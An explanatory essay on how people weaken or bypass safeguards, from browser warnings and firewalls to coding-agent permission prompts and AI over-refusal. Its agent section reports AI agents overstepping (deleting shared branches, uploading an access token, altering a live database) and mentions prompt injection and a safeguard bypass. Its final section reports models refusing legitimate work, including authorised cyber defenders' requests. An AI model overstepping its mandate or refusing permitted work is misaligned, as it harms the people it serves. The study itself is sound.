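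At least some people seemed to be paying attention. In 21.3% of cases where Firefox users reached the final dialog, they unticked the box that would have made the exception permanent. But Chrome users clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of certificate warnings.

Technical skill did not reliably make people more cautious. Firefox users on Linux continued past 34.8% of phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% on Windows, although Linux gives no extra protection against phishing. Users of Chrome's most experimental version continued past 54.8% of malware warnings, against 23.2% for the ordinary version. However, Linux users were slightly less likely than Windows users to click through Chrome's certificate warnings. Akhawe and Felt suggest that skilled users may feel more confident in their computers' security, be curious about blocked sites or feel patronised. The people most able to change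 a safeguard may be among the most likely to override it, but using Linux or an experimental browser is only a rough sign of expertise.

### Persuading people without informing them

In *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015), Felt, Ainslie and colleagues tried to write a certificate warning that people would understand. They replaced the technical language with short, plain sentences. They also made the safe choice a bright blue button and hid the option to continue to the site behind a link marked "Advanced".

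To find out which change mattered, they randomly assigned different warnings to a small share of people using pre-release versions of Chrome. Users turned back 30.9% of the time with the old warning, 32.1% with the new wording in the old layout, and 58.3% with the new wording in the new layout. Each figure is based on more than 4,000 warnings. After Google released the redesign to everyone, the share of warnings that users heeded rose from 37% to 62%, and it was still 61% several months later.

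People understood the new warning little better than the old ones. In a separate survey, the researchers asked what might happen if someone ignored the warning while checking email, and offered two answers. Only 49.2% of those who saw the new text chose the right one, about the same as guessing. Among those who saw the existing browsers' texts, between 36% and 39% did.

The redesign protected more people from real attacks, but it must also have turned more people away from harmless sites. Felt and colleagues couldn't tell which warnings were for real attacks, so they couldn't measure either effect. They also couldn't count the users who switched browsers because they never found the hidden link. They checked Chrome's help centre for complaints from such users and found none.

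The share of people heeding the warning held steady at the new figure over the following months. If familiarity always caused warning fatigue, that share should have fallen. Felt and colleagues point out that most users saw no more than one certificate warning a month. Warnings that rare may not give people enough practice at ignoring them.

### How attention declines

Psychologists call it habituation when people respond less to something they encounter repeatedly. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Anthony Vance and colleagues studied how this develops over days and weeks. They scanned participants' brains and tracked their eye movements while showing them security warnings over a five-day working week. Attention fell as the warnings repeated and partly recovered between days, but it still declined across the week.

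Attention fell much less for the warnings that changed their appearance from one showing to the next. A new colour or layout does not make a warning more likely to be true, so it should have made little difference if people were ignoring the warnings only because they judged them unreliable. This is good evidence that repetition can reduce attention without any judgement about how often the warnings are right.

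People looking at warnings in a brain scanner aren't making real decisions, so Vance's team also ran a three-week field experiment with people installing apps on their phones. Participants saw warnings about the private data each app requested. They became markedly less likely to heed these warnings over the three weeks, but the decline was slower for those whose warnings kept changing in appearance.

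Habituation may explain only part of how people respond to browser warnings. In *An experience sampling study of user reactions to browser warnings*, Reeder, Felt and colleagues (2018) surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users as they encountered real warnings and asked why they had heeded or ignored them. Users gave many reasons, which depended on the situation, and no single failure, such as habituation, accounted for most of the bad decisions. The survey may undercount inattention, because people can't easily report that they failed to notice something. But if habituation were the only cause, fewer people should have been able to give reasons specific to the site they were trying to visit.

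### User Account Control

Most people rarely see browser warnings. Microsoft's Windows Vista, released to consumers in 2007, prompted people much more often. Its User Account Control feature asked for confirmation whenever a program or the user tried to do something that required administrator rights, such as installing software or changing certain system settings.

Ben Fathi, a Microsoft vice-president, published the company's figures on Vista's prompts in a 2008 blog post, *User Account Control*. In Vista's first months, people saw at least one prompt in half of their sessions (a session ran from logon to logoff, or for 24 hours). By August 2008 this had fallen to a third, largely because software makers had stopped requiring administrator rights unnecessarily. Home users with administrator accounts approved 89% of prompts in the original Vista and 91% after its first major update. Fathi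 worried that they were answering out of habit.

Most Vista users left the User Account Control prompt on, despite its reputation as something everyone switched off. Microsoft's David Cross said in 2008 that 88% of them had it enabled. That is similar to the figure from the Fedora survey of SELinux, which had the same reputation. Both figures came from people who had agreed to share usage data, so they may not represent all users. But leaving the prompt on may not protect users much if they approve it nine times out of ten.

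Windows 7 reduced the number of prompts. A slider let people choose more or fewer, whereas Vista's ordinary settings had offered only on or off. By default, Windows 7 prompted users when a program tried to change the system, but no longer when they changed Windows settings themselves. In early 2009, testers showed that a program could exploit this exemption by imitating the user's actions to switch User Account Control off without triggering a prompt. Microsoft then required confirmation for changes to that setting.

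### What a coding agent's prompt asks

AI coding agents, which write programs and run commands for developers, have brought back frequent permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that Claude Code's original default made it impossible to start a large task and walk away.

A developer asked to approve a command has to work out what it does, what it will affect and whether that is what they wanted. Anthropic describes a user who asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are parallel versions of a project's code). The agent searched for branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. The command was valid and related to the request, so a user who only glanced at it could easily have approved it.

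A user who turns prompts off gives up this chance to intervene before the agent acts. Besides the deleted branches, Anthropic's internal log records an agent uploading an engineer's access token to a computing cluster and another trying to change the structure of a live database. Anthropic attributes all three incidents to overeager attempts to help. Prompts are also supposed to catch honest mistakes and attacks that take control of the agent through instructions hidden in a web page or file.

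The 97% approval rate that Anthropic reported in August 2026 was up from 93% earlier in the year. Both rates resemble Microsoft's, but careful users could also approve that often. A network detector raises an alarm because it finds something suspicious, whereas Claude Code displayed a prompt for every command, however ordinary. If 1 command in 1,000 were dangerous, an attentive user who refused only the dangerous ones would approve 99.9%.

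Users approve nearly every command, but they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, according to Anthropic. They are evidently able to say no. But they have more reasons to reject a plan, because it can be unsuitable without being dangerous. A plan also summarises a whole task, so reading it carefully takes less effort per action than reading every command.

### Does approval turn into a reflex?

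Anthropic's test with a planted dangerous command measures attention more directly than the approval rate does. Overall, 13.6% of testers stopped the command. About 17% stopped it when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

Warning fatigue would produce a drop of this size, but the drop might also have other causes. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people and doesn't follow anyone's attention over time. Anthropic doesn't report whether the command's timing was random. If it appeared late mainly for people who had raced through the earlier prompts, they would have been more likely to miss it anyway.

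Even at the better figure, about 83% of testers approved a dangerous command early in the session. Fatigue that built up during the session can explain only the further 12-point decline in rejections. Some testers may have brought the habit of approving from their everyday work, and others may not have recognised the danger. They were also in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, and the browser studies suggest that such settings make people less careful. Developers working on their own projects could reject dangerous commands considerably more often.

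Manual approval also seems to let harm through in real use. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those where an automated check made the decisions. But users chose which mode to run, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how common such harm is overall.

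### Fewer prompts through sandboxing

A sandbox makes many approval prompts unnecessary by limiting what a command can reach. In Claude Code, the operating system restricts which files and network addresses the agent's commands can access, as Anthropic's *Sandboxing* explains. The user sets these limits in advance, and the agent can run commands within them without asking each time.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced the feature and reported 84% fewer permission prompts in internal use. About one prompt in six remained. If all the prompts that disappeared were for harmless commands, the share of dangerous commands among the rest would be about six times as high as before, so each remaining prompt would be more worth reading. Anthropic has not shown that its staff read them more carefully, and people who work on the product may not be typical users.

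Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because users have to configure each new capability and tasks that need the network or the rest of the machine break the isolation. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that the company revised its designs after failures that included data leaving through permitted network routes. For example, an agent allowed to contact a file-sharing site could also send files there that it shouldn't.

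Another way to reduce interruptions is to screen each action automatically as it comes. In Anthropic's early tests, its check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from employees' sessions and missed 17% of 52 actions in which the agent had overstepped. Suppose again that 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous. At these rates, out of 100,000 actions, the check would stop 83 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 400 harmless ones, so roughly one block in six would be justified. If the user had to approve every action instead, only one prompt in 1,000 would concern a dangerous action.

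Users don't see most of these blocks. The check returns its decision to Claude, which tries another approach. The user has to step in only if the blocks accumulate. Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool with a similar feature, reports that about 7% of chats using that feature are interrupted at least once. Some of its business customers had previously seen roughly 40% of actions blocked. The figures aren't directly comparable, because one counts chats and the other counts actions.

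### Fatigue or earned trust?

Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved every action in about 20% of their sessions, compared with over 40% for people who had reached 750 sessions.

Anthropic interprets the rise as users steadily coming to trust the agent more. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent). Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but now do so by letting it work and stepping in when it goes wrong.

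Some evidence suggests the trust was deserved. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks set by Anthropic's staff doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. A developer who saw those results could sensibly have decided that fewer actions needed checking.

However, the extra interruptions are weak evidence of careful supervision. A user who approves every step can stop the agent by refusing the next one. Without prompts, the user can only stop it by interrupting, so interruptions should rise even if the user is watching less closely. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. In another 17% of interruptions, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These users were evidently watching some of the time, but mostly to keep the work on course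 rather than to prevent harm.

The experienced users may also have been different from the start. All the accounts in the comparison were created after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published the results five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then must have averaged about five a day. People who use the tool that heavily may always have wanted fewer interruptions, and Anthropic acknowledges that some users may just have been adjusting the default to suit their preferences.

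Fatigue and trust can also develop together. A developer who has approved 500 harmless commands has evidence that the agent is reliable, but also a lot of practice at clicking without reading. To separate the two, researchers could repeat the planted-command test with experienced developers working on their own projects. The command would appear at random times and would never run. If repeated prompts wear down attention, the same developer should catch fewer dangerous commands late in a session and more again the next morning, as the partial overnight recovery in Vance's study suggests. Trust based on the agent's record should not fade overnight, so it should not produce that recovery.

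If developers' trust in an agent is well founded, they should also supervise it more closely after it makes a serious mistake and less closely when its work is easy to undo. Anthropic's data from customers who build their own agents don't show whether they do. People were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. The complex tasks may have gone to more experienced users, as Anthropic suggests, or they may have involved so many steps that nobody was willing to approve each one. Complex tasks aren't necessarily dangerous, so a better test would compare how closely people supervise reversible and irreversible actions within the same task.

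## How do safeguards become useless while still switched on?

A developer who approves every prompt without reading it has to keep clicking, but an administrator can make a running firewall permanently useless by adding one broad rule.

A firewall controls which connections can pass between networks. Its administrator writes a list of rules, each naming a source, a destination, a service (such as web or email traffic) and an action. For each new connection, a typical firewall checks the rules in order and applies the first one that matches. The last rule usually blocks everything that no earlier rule allowed.

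| Order | Source | Destination | Service | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anywhere | Web server | Web | Allow |
| 2 | Office computers | Anywhere | Web | Allow |
| 3 | Anywhere | Anywhere | Any | Block |

Suppose a company's new billing program has to read from a database in another part of the network, and it must work by Friday evening. Its connection doesn't match rule 1 or rule 2, so rule 3 blocks it. A narrow rule would let the billing server reach the database server for database traffic only. But the program may also need to contact a login server and a licence server that its manual doesn't mention, and the administrator would discover each one when another test failed.

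The administrator instead adds a rule above rule 3 that allows any source to reach any destination for any service. The billing program works, but an outsider can now try to connect to the database too. Rule 3 is still on the list, but the firewall never reaches it.

On Monday, the administrator has as little reason to undo the change as one who left SELinux in permissive mode, and removing the rule might break the billing program. Over the following months, colleagues may set up other services without realizing that they depend on the rule. The temporary exception then becomes harder to remove.

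An auditor can confirm that a company has a firewall, that it is running and that its last rule blocks everything, and still miss an earlier rule that allows all traffic. To find that rule, the auditor has to read the rules in order or try to connect to something that should be closed. Users won't report the problem, because a firewall that allows everything never blocks them. SELinux in permissive mode is easier to catch, because a status check shows the mode.

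Cloud providers offer similar firewall rules, in which the address range `0.0.0.0/0` stands for the whole internet. A developer who allows that range in order to reach a database from home also lets everyone else try to connect. The database may still require a password, but the firewall no longer adds any protection.

### What was in real company firewalls?

Companies rarely let outsiders see their firewall rules, so most of the evidence comes from one researcher, Avishai Wool of Tel Aviv University. He led the development of a program that audits firewalls, and he analysed rule sets from organisations that used it or paid for an audit. He published the first results in *A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors* (Wool, 2004) and a larger study in *Firewall Configuration Errors Revisited* (Wool, 2009), which appeared in a journal the next year as *Trends in Firewall Configuration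 Errors* (2010).

| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Rule sets | 37 | 84 |
| Collected | 2000–2001 | 2003–2005 |
| Makers | Check Point | Check Point (54), Cisco (30) |
| Kinds of error checked | 12 | 36 |
| How common errors were | 9 of the 12 kinds appeared in more than half the firewalls | Median of 14 kinds per Check Point firewall and 6 per Cisco firewall |
| Broad rules | Almost 80% let any service in from outside | Over 60% allowed some source to reach any destination with any service |

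The last row comes closest to the billing example, but it can include firewalls that were only partly open. The second study counted a rule that allowed any service to any destination, even if it applied to only one source or other rules limited the damage. Wool also found that 42% of firewalls in the second study let in Microsoft's file-sharing and related services from outside. Several internet worms had used these services to spread.

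Wool didn't know what each company wanted its firewall to do, so he counted departures from published security guidelines. Some of these may have been harmless. The most common error in the second study, found in over 80% of firewalls, was letting more than 256 addresses send email directly to the outside, and Wool accepts that this may suit a small company. But a rule that broke no guideline could still have opened something the company meant to keep closed.

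The organisations were also not a random sample. Wool heard that some had bought the software because their rules had become too complicated to manage, so their rules may have been worse than average. He had co-founded the company that sold the software, which gave him a commercial interest. His percentages are good evidence that broad rules were common among companies that sought an audit around 2000 to 2005, but not of how common such rules are today.

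The configuration files don't record why anyone wrote a rule, but some of the broad ones were probably mistakes. On Cisco's firewalls, an administrator who forgot to give a port number (the number that identifies a service) opened every port. Other rule sets look more like compromises made under pressure. Wool describes firewalls that allowed all connections of the most common type, TCP, except those to a few risky ports, which stayed blocked because the rules blocking them came first. Whoever wrote these rules had noticed some of the danger but blocked only the ports they could think of.

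### Do complicated rule sets cause the errors?

Wool found more kinds of error in more complicated rule sets. For Check Point firewalls, his second study measured complexity as

complexity = (rules × interfaces) + objects

where an interface is a connection to one network and an object is a named machine or group of addresses. A firewall with 79 rules, 4 interfaces and 572 objects, which are the median values in his sample, scores 79 × 4 + 572 = 888. His fitted line then predicts

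errors ≈ 8 × log₁₀(888) − 10 ≈ 14.

Each tenfold increase in the complexity of a firewall's rule set adds about eight kinds of error. Wool concludes that complicated rule sets are too hard for administrators to manage and recommends giving a new part of the network its own small firewall.

The pattern would appear even if administrators handled long rule lists as carefully as short ones. Wool counted each kind of error once per firewall, however many rules caused it, and a longer list has more chances to include at least one bad rule. If every rule had a 1% chance of being far too broad, about 10% of ten-rule firewalls would contain such a rule, compared with 63% of hundred-rule firewalls. Splitting one large firewall into ten small ones would then leave the company with as many bad rules, although each would expose a smaller part of the network.

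Age may also matter. In the first study, firewalls running on Sun's Solaris system were the most expensive but, if anything, worse configured than the others. Wool suspected that they had longer histories and more administrators. That would fit with exceptions gradually accumulating without being removed, but neither study followed a firewall over time, so neither can show this.

Better defaults helped only some of these companies. Check Point's version 4.1 switched off three broad built-in rules and offered a set-up wizard that added two protective ones. The average number of errors fell from 9.63 in earlier versions to 7.17, about half the drop of five that Wool had hoped for. He thought this was most likely because customers who upgraded kept their old rules, including the insecure settings. Improving a safety default protects new customers but may do little for those who weakened the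 old one years ago.

In *Provably Secure Networks* (2017), researchers at the Technical University of Munich analysed their own department's firewall, which had about 2,983 rules in November 2013. Outsiders generally couldn't connect to internal machines, but there were many exceptions. The policy the researchers computed for the network did not exactly match the firewall's configuration. A mismatch isn't necessarily a security hole, but nobody could tell by reading through nearly 3,000 rules.

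### Apps that accept any certificate

Browsers let the user decide what to do about a faulty certificate, but in most other software the developer has already decided. An app should check the certificate's issuer and name, as a browser does. If it skips either check, the connection is still encrypted, but the other end may be an attacker.

Georgiev, Iyengar and colleagues (2012), in *The Most Dangerous Code in the World*, attacked a range of programs and found broken certificate checks in many that handled money or passwords. The certificates these programs wrongly accepted included valid ones belonging to a different website. The American bank Chase's Android app was one of these programs, so anyone running a malicious Wi-Fi hotspot could have collected its customers' login details.

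Most of these failures were mistakes. Amazon's payment library used cURL, a popular data-transfer tool, which had a setting with three possible values for checking the server's name. The default, 2, was the full check. Amazon's developers set it to "true", presumably to switch the check on, but cURL treated "true" as 1 and stopped checking the name properly. PayPal's developers made the same mistake while repairing an earlier fault. Stenberg (2012), who runs the cURL project, complained on its mailing list that the researchers had called his design "almost perversely bad" without first sending him a bug report or a suggestion.

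These developers wanted the safeguard on and weren't trying to avoid friction. If they had left the setting alone, their customers would have been safer. Georgiev and colleagues blame the design of the programming libraries, several of which also omitted some checks unless the developer added them.

Other developers switched the checks off themselves. Developers often test an app against their own server, whose certificate doesn't come from a recognised authority. The app correctly refuses to connect, and the quickest fix is a few lines of code that make it accept any certificate. If the developer forgets to remove those lines before release, every user gets an app without the protection. Georgiev and colleagues list testing among the causes. They also saw many cases in which developers had deliberately turned checking off while still telling users that the connection was secure, but they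 don't give a number.

The best-known figures come from *Why Eve and Mallory Love Android* (2012), by Sascha Fahl and others. The researchers searched Android apps for code that accepted any certificate or any server name, then tested 100 of the suspicious apps by hand and broke into the connections of 41. They captured login details for several major services. Because the tested apps already looked suspicious, the 41% rate doesn't apply to Android apps in general.

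Suspicious code also doesn't prove that an app is unsafe. In Threatpost's *Research Shows Serious Problems With Android App SSL Implementations*, the security researcher Jon Oberheide points out that many developers include an option to skip the check while debugging, but the finished app never uses that option. This approach is sensible because the exception applies only where it is needed.

Testing an app by attacking it can miss vulnerabilities. *Experimenting with SSL Vulnerabilities in Android Apps* (Bentham's Gaze, 2015) describes nine vulnerable apps that a code search found but live attacks missed. In seven of them, the fault was in ACRA, a crash-reporting library, and the researchers' simulated use of the apps hadn't triggered it. Georgiev and colleagues had identified ACRA as insecure three years earlier. The developers of those seven apps may never have known that part of their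 software accepted any certificate.

*Rethinking SSL Development in an Appified World* (Fahl, Harbach and colleagues, 2013) investigated the causes, extending the team's earlier work to iPhone apps and including interviews with developers of vulnerable apps. Developers described turning the check off to use test certificates and then forgetting to turn it back on. The researchers partly blamed tools that made it hard to use test certificates safely. An app that accepts every certificate still works normally, so neither user complaints nor ordinary testing will reveal the fault.

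### Web policies that let injected scripts run

Websites can weaken one of their own defences in much the same way. A content-security policy lists the sources from which a browser may run scripts on a site's pages. If an attacker gets past the site's other defences and inserts a script into a page, for example by hiding it in a comment, the browser should refuse to run it because it didn't come from an approved source.

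Many sites also have small scripts written into their pages, and a strict policy blocks those too. The owner can move them into separate files, which may mean rewriting much of the site, or mark each one as approved. A quicker fix is to add the keyword `unsafe-inline`, which allows scripts written into the page. The site works again, but in an ordinary policy the keyword also allows the attacker's script.

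*CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues, 2016) used a search engine's index to study the Content Security Policies of about 1.7 million hosts. About 95% of the distinct policies meant to restrict scripts were ineffective. More than 99% of the hosts with a policy got no protection from it against injected scripts, though some had probably adopted one for another purpose, such as stopping other sites from displaying their pages in a frame.

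Friction can't explain all of these failures. Of the 15 outside sources that policies most often approved for scripts, 14 hosted something an attacker could use to get around the policy. A site owner who took no shortcuts, avoiding `unsafe-inline` and listing only well-known sources, could therefore still be unprotected.

### When is it reasonable to remove a protection for speed?

In 2025, Canonical, the company that develops Ubuntu Linux, removed a protection against Spectre from one of its packages because the protection slowed the software. Spectre is a family of attacks on processors that researchers published in 2018. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions it will need next and runs them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results but leaves traces in its fast memory, and an attacker's program can sometimes use those traces to work out secret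 data. Defences against Spectre generally limit this prediction or clear the traces it leaves, which slows the processor.

Ubuntu disabled the protections only in Intel's Compute Runtime, which lets programs use an Intel graphics processor for general calculations such as physics simulations. The title of Schneier on Security's *Ubuntu Disables Spectre/Meltdown Protections* (2025) makes the change sound much broader. Fudzilla's *Canonical and Intel scrap GPU mitigations* (2025) reports that the protections in the kernel, the core of the operating system, stayed in place. Games didn't benefit because they don't use the affected software, according to PC Gamer's *Security mitigations in Intel's GPUs rob up to 20% of their compute*.

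Canonical expected disabling security mitigations to make computing on Intel Arc GPUs up to 20% faster, enough to cut an hour's calculation to 50 minutes. Temsamani's *Intel Arc GPUs gain 20% compute performance when disabling security mitigations* quotes Canonical engineer Shane McKee, who said the security teams at Canonical and Intel agreed that the kernel already dealt with Spectre, so the extra layer no longer added enough protection to justify the slowdown. The Compute Runtime would clearly warn anyone running a modified kernel without the patches.

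The companies knew of no attack that the change would make possible, but accepted that one might exist. Khan notes in *Ubuntu To Disable Intel GPU Security Mitigations To Improve Graphics Performance* that Intel was already distributing its own version of the software without the protection. This is somewhat reassuring, but we don't know how hard anyone had looked for attacks. The security writer Bruce Schneier agreed with the decision on his blog, saying that Spectre attacks are hard to carry out and that attackers have much easier ways into a system.

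Canonical and the administrator who opened the firewall both removed protection because it got in the way. But Canonical first checked what its protection still did and found that another safeguard covered the same threat. The administrator had no second firewall and only needed to know that the billing program would work.

The two changes also left different records. McKee (2025) listed the change in the package notice *intel-compute-runtime 24.52.32224.13-0ubuntu4 (Accepted)* as "Disable GPU Spectre mitigations", under his own name and with the number of a public bug report that gave the reasons. Anyone who disagreed could find out who had made the decision and why. Someone who finds the firewall rule two years later may not be able to tell whether the billing program still needs it, or whether the company still uses that program.

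A careful decision can still be wrong for some of the people it affects. LinuxSecurity objected that older systems without the kernel patches would lack the second safeguard the argument depends on, and that Intel's experience may not fully apply because Canonical packages the software differently. The warning helps users of those older systems only if they see it and act on it, and Vista's prompts and Chrome's certificate pages give little reason to expect that they will. Canonical also made the choice for every Ubuntu user of the software, including those who would gladly have given up the extra speed. If researchers find a new attack on graphics processors, the companies could use the public record to see exactly what to restore and release the protection in an update.

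## How often do AI models refuse legitimate work?

According to Canonical, its Spectre protection reduced a graphics processor's computing speed by up to 20%. Nobody has a comparable figure for the safeguards on AI models. In tests published in 2026, models refused from 0.01% to more than 90% of legitimate requests, depending on the model, the questions and whether the testers left the provider's filters on.

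### Two places where a request can stop

A request to a hosted model may have to pass a guardrail classifier, itself a small AI system, before the model answers it. To build its biology classifier, Anthropic wrote rules about what to block and what to allow, produced training examples from them, and trained the classifier on those examples. The model's own training may still lead it to refuse a request that the classifier lets through. Some providers also check the finished answer.

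Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent 7,664 test prompts, most of them harmless, to six models and counted blocks by input classifiers separately from refusals by the models themselves. Anthropic's input classifier stopped 794 of the prompts sent to Claude Opus 5, and the model refused another 790. Two older, smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini, had no input blocks, so all but one of their refusals came from the models themselves. Adding context to a conversation may get a model to comply after it has refused, but it cannot help with a request that never reaches the model.

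The classifier and the model both make mistakes because they have to judge a request mainly by its text, and harmless and harmful requests can read alike. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the germ they want to protect people from. Similarly, the scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure crash. In computer security, *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* cites a request to scan a private codebase for common vulnerabilities. The request could come from the owner or from somebody preparing a break-in.

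Other mistaken refusals are harder to justify. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) quotes an older model, Llama-3-8B, refusing to build a website because it would feature "debatable content". The website was unlikely to help an attacker, and the model seems to have reacted to the wording of the request.

Newer models pay more attention to what the user could do with the answer. Jordan took 265 prompts that models sometimes refused, all asking for something usable, such as instructions or code, and rewrote them to ask for an explanation of the same topic. The models consistently answered 263 of the rewritten prompts, so the subject alone evidently didn't cause the refusals. However, an explanation is little use to an engineer who needs the code.

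### Catching more means blocking more

A classifier typically scores each request on how harmful it looks, and the provider blocks those above a threshold it chooses. Suppose 100,000 requests arrive, 100 of them harmful, and the classifier scores them from 0 to 100.

| Block requests that score above | Harmful requests caught | Legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 60 | 100 |
| 50 | 90 | 1,000 |
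| 20 | 99 | 10,000 |

Lowering the threshold from 50 to 20 catches nine more harmful requests but also blocks 9,000 more legitimate ones. To catch those nine without blocking the 9,000, the provider needs a classifier whose scores separate harmful requests from legitimate ones more cleanly.

A model's trained tendency to refuse has no setting that adjusts it, but developers can shift it in other ways. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports tests of several models with and without the standing instructions that Anthropic's consumer app gives them. With the instructions, the share of harmful requests that Opus 5 assisted fell from 3.7% to 1.5%, while the share of benign requests it refused rose from 0.09% to 0.47%. The three other models tested both ways showed the same pattern. The instructions may not explain the whole change, because some of the tests without them also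 turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning.

Anthropic also tested models acting as coding agents. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 92.4% of malicious requests and completed 91.6% of permitted ones. Opus 5 refused 89.0% of the malicious requests and completed 99.8% of the permitted ones. A security professional would find Opus 5 far less annoying, though it refused about three fewer malicious requests in every hundred. Claude Mythos 5 refused 90.3% of the malicious requests and completed 99.6% of the permitted ones, so some models tell the two apart better than others.

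A model that refuses a lot isn't necessarily safe. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* compared 21 models, whose over-refusal rates ranged from 0.26% to 40.70%, and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between a model's over-refusal and its willingness to help with harmful requests. If the models differed only in how cautious they were, the correlation should have been strongly negative. They may also differ in how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and a model that does this poorly can refuse many harmless requests and still help with many harmful ones.

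Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that it believes are probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the margin for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, was much larger than for any earlier model. When a classifier blocks a request, a less capable model answers instead. Shortly after the release, Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked their technique more than 99% of the time, but acknowledged that the classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

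Fable 5 also launched with almost all biology questions blocked. In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's rules and retrained it, which reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests. Anthropic says the new version still generally catches harmful and ambiguous research requests but doesn't say what share, so we can't tell how much of the reduction came from identifying these requests more accurately and how much from letting more of them through.

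### What counts as a refusal?

Researchers began building tests for over-refusal when it became clear that a model could get a perfect safety score by refusing everything. XSTest, which Röttger and others introduced in 2023, includes 250 safe prompts that look unsafe. A model might wrongly refuse, for example, to explain how to "kill" a computer process. OR-Bench, by Cui and others, followed in 2024. Its Hard set contains 1,319 prompts in the version Jordan used.

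XSTest leaves recent models little room to improve. In Jordan's tests, the six models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of its prompts, compared with 6.2% to 32.8% of OR-Bench's Hard set and 15.2% to 45.2% of a newer collection called FalseReject. The harder tests use prompts chosen to provoke refusals, so their results are useful for comparing models but don't show how often an ordinary user gets refused.

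The results also depend on how researchers recognise a refusal. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) had a language model sort replies into direct answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals, and counted both kinds of refusal. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) compared the opening words of each reply with a list of standard refusals and ignored the rest. The second method takes little computation but can overcount or undercount refusals. GPT-5 mini often begins with a refusal phrase and then answers, so when Jordan tried a similar method on all the test prompts, it counted 32.8% of the replies as refusals. Two other AI models that read the full replies agreed that only 20.9% were refusals. Opus 5 tends to refuse more conversationally, and the opening-words method counted 7.0% of its replies as refusals, compared with 11.5% for the two judges.

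The choice of test makes an even larger difference. Here are four results for harmless prompts sent to Opus 5 in the summer of 2026.

| Test | Model refused | Classifier blocked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own prompts | 0.09% | Not tested | Unknown |
| XSTest | 0.4% | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| OR-Bench, Hard set | 6.2% | 17.4% | 23.6% |
| FalseReject | 15.7% | 13.0% | 28.7% |

Anthropic's prompts cover sensitive but acceptable subjects in 16 policy areas and seven languages, and a response counts as a refusal if the model declined to engage. The company ran the test without the classifiers that customers encounter. On OR-Bench's Hard set, Opus 5 is the fourth least restrictive of Jordan's six models when the classifier's blocks are included, but would appear to be the least restrictive if they were left out.

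Testing a model without its classifiers can be misleading, as Fable 5 shows. Anthropic found that the model alone refused just 0.01% of benign requests, the lowest rate in the company's comparison. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports the results of outside tests with the classifiers switched on. Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, found that Fable 5 fell back to a weaker model on roughly 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. Vals AI, another testing company, reported a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions. It published one set of scores that accepted the weaker model's answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure, because it isn't obvious whether a user who gets a weaker model's answer has been refused.

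Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

OpenAI also tests its models separately from the filters around them. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than earlier models did, and was less likely to refuse harmless ones or lecture the user. OpenAI has trained Astra to refuse more readily when it has flagged a user as possibly high-risk, so two people can send the same request and get different answers.

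### The cyber-defence competition

Campbell and colleagues studied requests from people who needed the answers, whereas benchmarks use prompts written or selected to test a model. They analysed 2,390 conversations, each consisting of one request and one reply, from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which teams of American students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request came from an authorised defender, so the researchers treated every refusal as a mistake.

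The models refused 12.2% of the requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, 6.6%. Refusal rates also varied with the subject and wording of the request.

| Type of request | Refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (configuring a machine to resist attack) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
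| Log analysis | 0% |
| With attack vocabulary, such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Without attack vocabulary | 11.2% |
| With a claim of authorisation or a defensive role | 21.8% |
| Without such a claim | 11.6% |

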